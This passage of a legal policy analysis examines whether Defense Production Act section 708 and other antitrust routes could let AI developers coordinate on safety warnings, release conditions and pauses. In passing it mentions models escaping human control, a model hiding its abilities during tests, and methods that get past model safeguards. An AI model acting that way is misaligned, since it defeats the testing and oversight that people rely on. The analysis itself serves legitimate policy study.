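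Established companies could use the same meetings to protect their position. Roy Prewitt of the FTC made this complaint about the 1951 oil agreement, and it applies to rocket motors because so many newcomers want to enter the market. Breaking Defense reported that the administration had invested $1 billion in L3Harris's rocket motor business. If the Pentagon calls all the motor makers together, it will be their customer and an investor in one of them. The other companies might reasonably worry that the group will favor L3Harris when it decides which factory gets orders first.

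The nuclear order also favors companies that have reached certain milestones, and industry members sit on the consortium's steering committee. The utilities provide some protection against high prices because they buy the fuel. But a utility has less reason to fight an increase where regulators let it pass fuel costs on to its customers, and households are not participants.

Another objection is that the government now treats almost any important industry as part of national defense. One applicant asked how the nuclear weapons agency fitted into the consortium, since the DPA concerned "defense related production." The Energy Department replied that "energy security is national security" and pointed to the energy emergency Trump had declared in January 2025. In its rule, the department also cites the global race in artificial intelligence, partly because data centers need so much electricity.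 Grabow of the Cato Institute, who criticizes the Act's widening definition of national defense, could fairly count this as another example.

The Department's legal position is still strong, because Congress added energy production to the definition in 1980. A plaintiff who thought the consortium had little to do with defense would have a better chance challenging the necessity finding. The Justice Department has made three such findings for nuclear fuel, and its notices do not show how hard it looked for an alternative.

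## AI companies seek protection from antitrust law, 2023 to 2026

The federal government first used the Defense Production Act on AI to collect information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training the largest models, those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, protections against theft and safety test results. In January 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the requirement was about to take effect. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

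The order did nothing to help companies work together. A developer whose model failed a safety test had to tell the Commerce Department, but had no antitrust protection if it then suggested to its rivals that they all stop.

Soon after the order, some people working on AI safety noticed that section 708, an existing law, might provide that protection. They had in mind a plan by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which all developers would pause certain work when one company's model proved dangerous. Such a pause could be an illegal agreement to limit supply.

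The idea has attracted little attention since. Felstead did not mention section 708 among the legal options he described in March 2026, and neither does Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which argues for a new law. Speed is probably part of the reason. The article argues that a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw should be able to call another company right away, and a section 708 agreement would help with that only if the government had set it up beforehand. The companies have also asked for less government involvement than section 708 requires.

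### What rivals can already discuss

Much safety cooperation is probably legal already. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks joint tests, incident reports and shared evaluation models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that developers can legally do more joint safety work than the public debate suggests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. SpaceXAI and the smaller developers do not belong to it.

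The risk often comes from commercial information that companies reveal along with safety information. If two developers test each other's unreleased models, each learns roughly how good the other's next product is and when it might go on sale. A company that knows its rival will release nothing before June can hold back its own model until May, or stop discounting its current one. Customers then get less competition, even though neither company has promised anything. The companies could reduce this risk by sending test results only to safety staff and leaving out launch dates.

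Other plans would be illegal even if the companies spent every extra dollar on safety. Felstead gives the example of two developers that fix prices by agreeing not to sell their safest models below a certain amount, so that they can afford more safety research. They might also divide the market, with one serving businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work. Courts usually apply the per se rule to both price fixing and market division.

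Companies have been cautious about cooperating even where it would help them commercially, as it would in detecting distillation. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which can reproduce much of the other model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed information about large distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. Companies can more easily spot a campaign that spreads its questions across several services if they compare suspicious accounts and network addresses.

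Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

Meserole represents companies that would benefit from antitrust protection, and the Just Security article comes from people who developed a similar legislative proposal in 2025. The article also acknowledges that rivalry and personal dislike limit cooperation between the companies. But distillation threatens every leading developer's business, so rivalry is a weak explanation for their failure to discuss it, and legal caution probably contributes.

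### Four designs for a pause

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successor without human help. The institute said AI had not reached this point but was speeding up its own development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic did not offer to stop alone, because another company would take the lead.

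Under Anthropic's conditions, several well-funded developers in several countries would have to pause on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Under Alaga and Schuett's plan, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, other developers receive a warning, and all of them stop work on similar models and publish no related research. Work resumes only after the developers have investigated the danger and met certain safety thresholds. The plan has four versions, and Felstead finds that the antitrust risk rises as the companies commit more firmly to one another.

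In the loosest version, the companies promise nothing and the public pressures them to stop. This carries little antitrust risk, because a developer that reads about a rival's failed test and decides on its own to pause has made no agreement. But the developer may well not pause. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking all developers to pause for six months, and none did.

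A formal contract would give the companies more confidence in one another, but it carries the most legal risk. Competitors would be promising to develop and sell less, and courts usually condemn such promises under the per se rule.

A shared auditor could make the arrangement somewhat easier to defend. Each developer would sign its own contract with the same outside auditor and promise to stop when the auditor told it to. No developer would formally promise anything to a competitor. But if OpenAI's model failed, the auditor would tell Google to stop similar work too, and Google would have known this when it signed.

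A plaintiff could compare the shared auditor to the cinema chain in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked each to impose certain terms on competing cinemas. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors from how they responded.

The developers could reply that courts should judge a pausing scheme under the rule of reason if an independent auditor applies fixed tests. The Court used that standard in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, because teams must agree on some rules to have a game at all. Felstead thinks such precedents could give developers an arguable case, but the comparison seems a stretch because developers plainly can sell models without a pausing scheme. The NCAA, which runs college sports, also lost because the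 Court found that its limits on televised games harmed competition.

The fourth version, a law requiring the pause, avoids this problem because the companies would be obeying the law.

To make a private pause work, the companies would want written commitments, warnings, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that each of these would also help a plaintiff prove in court that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

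Even under the rule of reason, the developers would face the 1978 *Professional Engineers* ruling, in which the Supreme Court called the engineers' safety argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no dealings with them. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, which weakens this distinction.

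A better argument for the developers is that their restriction could be narrow. The engineers banned competitive bids on every project, whether simple or dangerous, while a pause could cover only models that had failed a test and others like them. A judge might find that more reasonable. A company would still take a risk by relying on this argument, because the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was too dangerous, and a pause more or less assumes that.

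### A request made in public

By July 2026 the government and AI companies were discussing voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). An executive order had called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. Some developers might be willing to give officials 90 days, but a company that did so alone would give its rivals a two-month advantage. If several developers agreed on 90 days, they would be agreeing on when to sell their products, even though the government would benefit.

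In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. He warned that in as little as six months, AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. She also noted that developers had nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver like the one Amodei wanted from the US government.

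Four AI subscribers soon used these public statements as evidence in their lawsuit, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Their complaint cites Amodei's written remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

The remarks could help either side. A jury might see them as a public offer and acceptance by people who knew they needed permission. The companies can reply that people who ask for permission to make an agreement have presumably not made it yet. They can also cite *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts suggesting an actual agreement, because rivals often behave alike for their own reasons. But the suit gives executives a reason to say less about slowing down.

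### Washington's response

On September 15 FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He feared that the regulations would protect established companies by keeping out newcomers. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that this was his personal opinion and that he did not name Anthropic. Ferguson also said that Trump would set the government's AI policy.

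Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported similar hostility from the administration. A moat is business slang for an advantage that keeps competitors out. According to the article, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This is hard to reconcile with the "narrow waiver" that Amodei said he wanted, although an exemption for safety talks could seem narrow to the companies and broad to an antitrust official if the talks covered product release dates.

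Ferguson makes a good point about combining the two requests. A private pause alone could help newcomers, who could keep working while the leaders paused. The leaders would be much safer from competition if regulation also made entering the market expensive. But this worry applies less to sharing warnings about security flaws, which small developers also need.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington shows more leadership. Amodei may sincerely fear disaster, and his company might also profit from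 a slowdown, so his motives do not determine whether a particular agreement would be useful.

The administration was friendlier to other forms of coordination. In April 2026 it promised to help companies work together against distillation, according to Just Security. On September 29 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies would strengthen their internal controls and have an independent auditor check them. A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports.

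Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only regulation, legal liability and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord may change less than the ceremony suggested, because some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised.

A president had signed an accord with several competitors, but the signature did not make it a section 708 agreement. There is no sign that the government held the required drafting meetings or that the Attorney General made a necessity finding, so the companies should not expect the accord to give them an antitrust defense. They probably do not need one for the commitments Rugaber and colleagues describe, because each company promised to have its own controls checked and the reported terms do not require one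 company to stop when another's model fails. Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor is risky under antitrust law because it would involve that requirement.

Trump also showed little interest in a pause. On the day he signed the accord, he promised he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed different ways to slow down. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic decided this alone, the delay carries little antitrust risk.

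Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). If the companies made this agreement among themselves, it would closely resemble Alaga and Schuett's formal contract and carry similar risks.

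### Other routes to legal protection

Companies have several alternatives to section 708. Some already exist, while others would need action by Congress or the antitrust agencies.

| Route | Protection | Speed | Government oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it intends to sue; others still can | Usually months | The Department reviews the plan beforehand |
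| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason and, after notice, actual rather than treble damages | Fairly quick once companies have a contract | Companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC |
| New collaboration guidelines | Explain how the two agencies will judge joint work; courts can disagree | The agencies must first write them | Ordinary antitrust enforcement |
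| 2015 cyber information-sharing law | Exempts sharing and assistance against cyber threats | Immediate for activities it covers | No prior approval |
| Schiff–Banks proposal | A defense for sharing information about AI risks and coordinating delays | Congress must first pass it | Companies notify the Attorney General of delays |
| Legal duty to stop | Companies obey the law and need no agreement with one another | Congress must first pass it | Depends on the law |
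| Section 708 agreement | A defense against federal and similar state antitrust claims | Eight to eleven months to the first plans in recent cases | Officials initiate, approve and supervise the agreement |

Several of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted thought that guidance or a business review letter would help, and one asked for "prompt (!)" answers. The Justice Department aimed to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days. A business review letter would suit a planned program of joint testing, because the companies can describe what they will share.

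The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would also suit planned testing. Felstead thinks it probably covers jointly designed tests and shared technical benchmarks. But the rule-of-reason guarantee applies to companies "making or performing a contract," and Just Security argues that AI researchers often need to cooperate faster and less formally than a contract allows. Each seems right about a different kind of work. Two companies can sign a contract before they begin joint testing, but when an engineer discovers a security flaw, her company may not already have a contract with every company that needs to know.

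The same law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow a time-limited pause in response to a specific danger, under a process that outsiders can review.

New guidelines might be easier to obtain. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked the public what should replace the guidelines, and several groups have asked the agencies to address AI safety.

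Restoring the old text would not be enough. It gave special reassurance to collaborations whose members held no more than 20 percent of a market, or to research projects with at least three independent competitors. The leading AI developers would probably have trouble meeting either condition. New guidelines could instead list acceptable forms of safety testing and say when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause. One of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance because officials can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law, but this is also a weakness for a company planning years of cooperation.

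The government followed a similar path on cybersecurity. In April 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not obstruct the legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Companies remained uncertain, so Congress passed the information-sharing law in December 2015. The law may protect an AI company that warns another about a stolen password or malicious software. Congress did not write it to cover information about a model that helps someone design a biological weapon, or an agreement to delay that model's release.

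### The Schiff–Banks proposal

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, want to extend the 2015 approach to AI. On July 13, 2026, they filed an amendment to the annual defense bill, printed just after *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) in the Congressional Record. Ten days later, they and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act.

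The amendment covers models that could help build dangerous weapons, seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, escape human control or improve themselves in a way that creates one of these risks. It also covers theft and certain other threats from foreign adversaries. Companies could exchange information and help one another to reduce these risks.

They could also coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. They would first have to give the Attorney General written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the delay. They would not need his approval or a necessity finding, and no official would have to attend their meetings. These terms are much closer to what Amodei asked for than section 708 is.

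Companies would still have a difficult case in court, because they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a listed risk, with at most an "insubstantial" part of their exchange serving other purposes. If two developers delayed a model that could help hackers, and an executive wrote that the delay would also give the sales team time to catch up, a plaintiff would certainly use that message. Under section 708, by contrast, the plaintiff has to prove that a company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

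The amendment is also unclear about whether a coordinated delay is itself lawful. It protects companies that exchange "information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, but does not explicitly protect the delay. Because the notice requirement refers to a "proposed coordinated delay," a court would probably conclude that Congress meant to protect the delay too. Companies would still want clearer wording before they stopped a costly training run.

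The amendment's information-sharing exemption explicitly excludes price fixing and dividing up markets, but this provision does not mention coordinated delays. A side deal on prices would still be hard to defend, because the companies would have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose. According to Just Security, the later bill would also let the Justice Department ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law. Even companies acting in good faith could face such an order if their cooperation was likely to make the danger worse.

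The senators presented their bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage. The announcement from Senator Jim Banks' office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), lists supporters ranging from Google to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. It discusses sharing information about threats at length but does not mention delaying releases. Some supporters may therefore care much more about distillation than about a pause, and they might withdraw their support if the debate turned to slowing down AI.

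Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption apparently did not last, and Congress does not appear to have passed the separate bill either.

Congress could avoid the need for an exemption by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. But Congress or a regulator would have to define the threshold carefully. If the law only told developers to stop when a model became "too dangerous," they might meet to decide what that meant, and they would need antitrust protection for the meeting.

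## Whether AI safety coordination could qualify

Section 708 is already in force, while Congress may never pass a new law for AI companies. Nobody has tried using section 708 for AI, so the easiest way to see what it could cover is to compare hypothetical agreements with the statute. No company or agency has proposed the three below in this form.

Example A is a warning agreement. If a test shows that a model can give real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, participants tell one another within two days. They also describe any method that gets past a model's safeguards. Only named safety staff receive the reports, which leave out prices and launch dates.

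Example B is a release agreement. Participants run the same tests on every new model and promise not to release one that lacks certain safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with dangerous viruses. Each company still decides what to charge and when to release a model that meets the conditions.

Example C is a pause agreement. Government testers give each new frontier model access to a copy of the power grid's control systems. If a model can shut down the grid without human help, its developer stops training it, and the other participants stop training models that score about as well. The pause lasts 60 days, and officials can extend it once.

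### Threats and the definition of national defense

The President would first have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. A plaintiff might object that the threat is indirect because an AI model harms nobody until a criminal uses it. But the executive branch seems to read "direct" loosely. In the June 2026 munitions memorandum, Trump found such a threat in limited factory capacity and fragile supply chains, which mainly cause harm if a war uses up the weapons.

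The President would also have recent evidence about AI from a joint statement that the National Security Agency and two other federal cybersecurity offices issued on December 2, 2026. The agencies expected "inevitable widespread use" of advanced AI, including by criminals and foreign adversaries. That would support a finding about a model that can attack the grid. It would give less support to a finding that competition among AI companies makes all of them careless, because more has to go wrong before carelessness hurts anyone.

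The agreement must then help provide for national defense, and three parts of the Act's definition of that term matter most for AI. Homeland security includes preventing terrorist attacks and reducing the country's vulnerability to them, so keeping a model from helping someone build a biological weapon fits. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health, so protecting the grid from cyberattacks fits too. Emergency preparedness covers disasters that people cause by accident, which might include a developer losing control of a model.

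All three agreements could therefore qualify if they are limited to these dangers. If participants in the release agreement added a rule about teenagers' use of chatbots, that rule would probably fall outside the definition, even if it were sensible. A pause meant to give workers time to find new jobs would probably fall outside it too.

The definition has been broad in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that administrations have used the Act for purposes ranging from missiles to deliveries of baby formula. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, points out that the definition also covers renewable energy. But a pending Senate bill would add housing, which suggests that the definition has limits. The House bill to renew the Act would add public health emergencies, and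 a plaintiff could cite that as evidence that such emergencies are not covered now. For biological risks, FEMA's pandemic agreement is a good answer to that argument, because the government made it under the existing definition.

The wording could also cause a small problem, because the Act defines national defense as "programs" for homeland security and the other purposes. A very literal judge might ask which government program a dangerous model threatens. The sponsoring agency could avoid this by naming a program in the agreement, such as one to protect power companies from hackers. If Congress lets the definitions lapse after December 11, all three agreements would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "national defense," which clearly covers an attack on military networks but may not cover a laboratory accident.

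### Sharing warnings

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did something close to the warning agreement. While testing unreleased models, they separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Their statement does not mention section 708, and there is no sign that the government used it.

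The companies probably took little antitrust risk. They did not say whether they had shown each other the details, but a flaw in encryption that everybody uses reveals little about either company's prices or next product. Both also moved up their own switch to newer encryption to the first half of 2027, but this changes how they protect their systems and does not reduce what they sell.

The episode gives the Attorney General a reason to doubt that the warning agreement is necessary. If each company can report to the government, and the government can warn the others, the companies may not need to talk to one another. Relaying information through the government works well for a simple warning, but less well for technical details. Suppose OpenAI finds a series of prompts that gets its model to break a common encryption method. Google would need the prompts to check its own unreleased model,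 and engineers from both companies might have to work through the results together. Officials could pass messages between them, but only if they understood both models well.

The Attorney General would also have to consider what companies can share under existing law. The 2015 law on cyber threats already protects much of the cyber half of the agreement, but the biological half has no comparable protection. The 2015 law's protections last only until December 11, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If the protections lapse, the necessity finding becomes easier to make.

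Felstead thinks most sharing of safety information is probably legal already, and the more clearly legal it is, the harder it is to show that companies need a section 708 agreement to do it. The Attorney General could still make the finding if he had evidence that legal fears were keeping companies from sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's testimony about its members' caution over distillation is evidence of that kind, but the Attorney General would want similar evidence about biological and cyber risks.

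Participants must be reasonably representative of their industry or a segment of it, and the right group depends on the danger. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that on December 2, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly supported a faster move to newer encryption. Several of these companies matter mainly because they run networks or cloud services. An agreement about what models can do would also need Meta and SpaceXAI, which build large models but were not on the list. An agreement about repairing encryption might need Cloudflare more than either of them.

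A wider group would be fairer to small developers but would give more people access to attack methods. The agency could resolve this by admitting any developer, regardless of size, once its model reaches a certain score on a dangerous-capability test.

The terms of the warning agreement are fairly easy to write, because a plan of action can list the tests, what a report must contain and who may read it. The main risk is that the plan won't cover a danger nobody foresaw. If the plan covers only biological and cyber results, and an engineer discovers that a model hides its abilities during tests, her report to a rival company might fall outside the antitrust defense. The plan could reduce this risk by also covering any behavior that makes those test results unreliable.

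### Conditions for release

Participants in the release agreement promise to use the same tests and not to release a model that lacks the safeguards. They probably don't need section 708 for the tests, because the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already covers much joint testing.

That law does not cover the promise about releases, because the promise would restrict what participants sell. The Attorney General could therefore limit the section 708 agreement to that promise and let the companies write the tests under the other law.

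The government would still have to ask whether the developers' promise was necessary. Companies could instead publish their test results and let customers choose the safer model, but this may not work for biological weapons, because most victims of an attack would not be customers. A developer that spends two months building better filters could lose business to one that skips them, even if every developer would prefer that they all do the work. The government could also wait to see whether the voluntary accord of September 2026 was enough. A finding of necessity would be much stronger after a company had released a poorly protected model under that accord.

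Representation matters more for release conditions than for warnings, because a release condition can drive a competitor out of business. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run and change the model. A user can then remove most filters. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed that every model must have filters that users cannot remove, they would in effect be agreeing not to publish the weights of powerful models. Companies that publish weights should therefore take part in writing that rule. Outsiders could ignore it, but they might lose customers if large buyers started to require it.

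A plan would also need to describe the safeguards exactly. If it required only "adequate protection against misuse," a company that delayed a model for six months would have trouble proving that the agreement covered the delay. The plan could instead require that outside testers get dangerous answers in no more than one of every thousand attempts. It would also have to define "release," since developers often update their models and sometimes let selected customers use them early.

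### Can a production law support a pause?

Whether the pause agreement could qualify is a harder question, because every known section 708 agreement since 1975 has aimed to increase the supply of something or move it to where people need it. Participants in a pause would instead promise to make less.

The companies' best argument is that in 2009 Congress removed the requirement that agreements expand productive capacity and supply. In *Stone v. INS* (1995), the Supreme Court said that courts presume Congress intends an amendment to have a real effect. A judge who still required every agreement to expand production would be restoring the requirement Congress removed.

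Other parts of the statute also support the argument that AI safety coordination could qualify. The definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and one way to protect the power grid is to keep attackers from getting a model that can shut it down. Congress excluded limits on output from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but not from section 708.

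A plaintiff would first cite the Act's name and then the section's heading, which still mentions expanding production. Courts sometimes give weight to headings, as the Supreme Court did in *Yates v. United States* (2015), when it relied partly on one to decide that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a law against destroying evidence. But the heading in the U.S. Code also mentions "preparedness programs," and a pause could count as one even though it would not expand production.

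The Act's declaration of policy gives equally mixed support for a pause in AI development. Congress described the Act as giving the President authority to shape preparedness programs and to "maintain and enhance the domestic industrial base." A pause by the country's leading AI developers would not obviously enhance that base. But the declaration also covers preparing for disasters and terrorism and protecting critical infrastructure, and a pause might serve both purposes.

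Past practice favors the plaintiff, since the government also uses the rest of the Act mainly to increase supply. In October 2026 the administration said that DPA funding would increase the output of American refineries, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). When the Department of Justice approved the revised nuclear agreement, it said that such agreements are meant to help companies "contribute to the national defense" more efficiently. Shutting down a training run is not a contribution in the usual sense, and may not be one at all.

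The best precedent for a pause is still the credit program of 1951. Congress banned such agreements in 1952 and repealed the ban in 1969, which would have made little sense if section 708 could never cover an agreement to do less business. But Congress has rewritten the section since then, and the lenders limited credit to speculators partly to leave more money for defense factories. The government rationed metals during the Korean War for a similar reason, dividing aluminum and copper between military and civilian users (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

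A pause could follow the same pattern. Suppose a model fails the grid test, the participants use their idle computers and engineers to find and repair the flaws it exploited, and the pause ends when the power companies have installed the repairs. The participants would then be temporarily giving up some output to produce something the country needs for its defense. Anthropic and OpenAI made a related point about encryption, saying that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act."

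A court would be more likely to accept a delay in releasing the model than a halt to training. Once a company sells access to a model, attackers can try to use it against the grid. A model still in training threatens the grid only if someone steals it, employees misuse it or it escapes control. These dangers may be serious, but the government would need evidence of them. A slowdown to give safety research time to catch up would be even harder to defend, because it would have no clear end and would not be aimed at protecting a particular piece of infrastructure.

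The necessity finding would push the agreement in the same direction. The Attorney General would have to ask why the developer of the failed model could not stop alone, and why its rivals could not keep training but delay their releases. If the rivals' models are a few weeks from the same ability and their security is poor, a joint halt might be the only thing that works. If their models are a year behind, a joint halt would mostly protect the failed model's developer from losing customers.

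The joint statement on encryption could also be used against a pause. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries." They were talking about cryptography, where a weakness exists whether or not anyone looks for it, but a plaintiff could still ask how an American pause protects the grid when a foreign developer will have a similar model by spring. The companies could answer that this still leaves time for repairs, which is a good defense of a short pause but not of a long one.

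The statute requires only a representative group of participants, but the pause agreement would be of little use unless nearly every American frontier developer joined, because a single company that stayed out could take the others' customers. An independent auditor could also take part and would probably have the same protection as the developers, because the antitrust defense is available to "any person" who meets the conditions.

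Exact terms matter most here because the defense covers only what the agreement or plan allows. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence. Felstead points out that the charter does not define such a project or how close it must be. The pause agreement's phrase "models that score about as well" is also too vague. A plan should specify the score, the amount of computing power that counts as training, and the official who decides when the pause begins.

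### How the three examples compare

The ratings in this table are legal judgments about constructed examples. No court or agency has ruled on any of them.

| Test | A: Warning agreement | B: Release agreement | C: Pause agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | Likely for biological and cyber risks | Likely for the same risks | Likely for a model that fails the grid test; doubtful for competition in general |
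| National defense | Homeland security and critical infrastructure | The same, if the safeguards address only these dangers | Critical infrastructure, if the pause protects something specific |
| Necessity finding | Hard where companies can already share legally; easier for biological risks | Weak for shared tests; plausible for the promise about releases | Plausible if a delay in releases would not be enough |
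| Representative group | Developers of dangerous models, plus others who can repair the damage | Large and small developers, including those that publish weights | Nearly all US frontier developers, for practical reasons |
| Specific terms | Fairly easy | Possible with exact pass marks | Hard, especially for rivals' "similar" models |
| Limit on output | Little or none | Some, because it can delay a release | The main purpose |
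| Overall | Best chance | Reasonable chance if narrow | Uncertain; best for a short delay tied to repairs |

The necessity test and the purpose test favor different agreements. Companies need section 708 most for a pause, which fits the Act's purpose least well, and least for warnings, which clearly help national defense. The release agreement may therefore be the most useful of the three, because it carries real antitrust risk and still looks like an ordinary safety standard.

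### What a court could review

A challenge to the President's view of the facts would almost certainly fail. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the general law on reviewing agency decisions does not apply to the President. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it refused to review how a President used discretion that a statute gave him. Section 708 gives the President broad discretion because he only has to find that conditions "may" pose a threat.

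In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to an agency's reading. A judge could therefore accept that a model threatens the grid and still hold that section 708 does not authorize a pause. Courts also tend to read exceptions to antitrust law narrowly.

The judge might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that Congress used vague words to give the executive branch a vast new power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. He was writing about the compulsory powers in Title I, and the doctrine fits a voluntary agreement less well. But a President who used a 1950 law to let an entire industry stop work would still be claiming a power with huge economic effects, though the warning agreement would hardly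 raise the issue.

The necessity finding is easier to challenge in court than the President's finding because an agency makes it. A subscriber could ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary, or argue later in an antitrust suit that its defects meant the government never properly approved the agreement. The Department of Justice gave no specific reasons in its notices on nuclear fuel. That may be enough for a group that wants more fuel, but for a pause the Department would be wise to explain in detail why each milder option would fail. The companies should insist on this because they would pay any damages.

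### Finding a sponsor

Several departments could sponsor an AI agreement, but none is an obvious choice. Commerce knows the industry, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested frontier models. But Commerce does not appear to have its own section 708 rules, so it would have to write some or establish that it could use FEMA's.

The Department of Homeland Security could start sooner, because it includes FEMA, which already has rules. It also includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so it would suit the warning agreement. The Department of Energy has new rules and national laboratories with expertise in dangerous technologies, but it would probably need to amend the sentence in those rules about expanding supply before it sponsored a pause.

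The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, has a Super Intelligence Security Center, named after the administration's term for advanced AI. Trump's munitions memorandum delegated authority to make agreements "to help provide for the national defense," in a sentence that doesn't mention munitions. But the finding behind the memorandum concerned only munitions, so a new finding on AI would be much safer than relying on the existing one.

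The President can settle who is in charge with a short order. In September 2026 he amended the 2012 delegations so that Interior and Energy could each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). An order cannot as easily supply missing expertise. An official who did not understand a test result could attend every meeting and still fail to supervise the agreement effectively.

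### Keeping secrets with officials in the room

Developers would need to protect training methods and unreleased models, which are valuable to competitors, and attack methods, which are dangerous no matter who has them. The existing rules on closed meetings and confidential business information cover most of the commercial material.

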